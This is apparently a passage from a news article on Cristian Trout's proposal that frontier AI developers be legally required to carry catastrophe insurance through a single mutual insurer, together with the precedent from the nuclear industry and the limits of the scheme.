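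Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, therefore thinks the law should require frontier developers to carry insurance. The insurance would cover catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude, but not everyday errors, which customers already punish. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't pay for the research.

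A single insurer would avoid one common failure, where competing insurers charge too little for risk to win customers. A mutual would also give each developer a financial reason to watch the others. Nuclear power is a partial precedent. According to Arbel, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry created its own body to instil safety norms before regulators had written them into rules.

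Some insurers have also failed by encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. With AI, the hardest problem for insurers is telling careful developers from careless ones, because there is no record of catastrophes to base premiums on and even developers can't measure the danger well. An insurer that could tell them apart might adjust its requirements faster than a legislature could amend the law, which would suit a technology that changes every few months.

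A mutual owned by a handful of developers would also be too small to pay for a disaster that cost trillions of dollars, so its premiums would reflect only the part it could pay. A government could require foreign developers to be insured before they sell in its market, but the rule would not cover developers that don't sell there.
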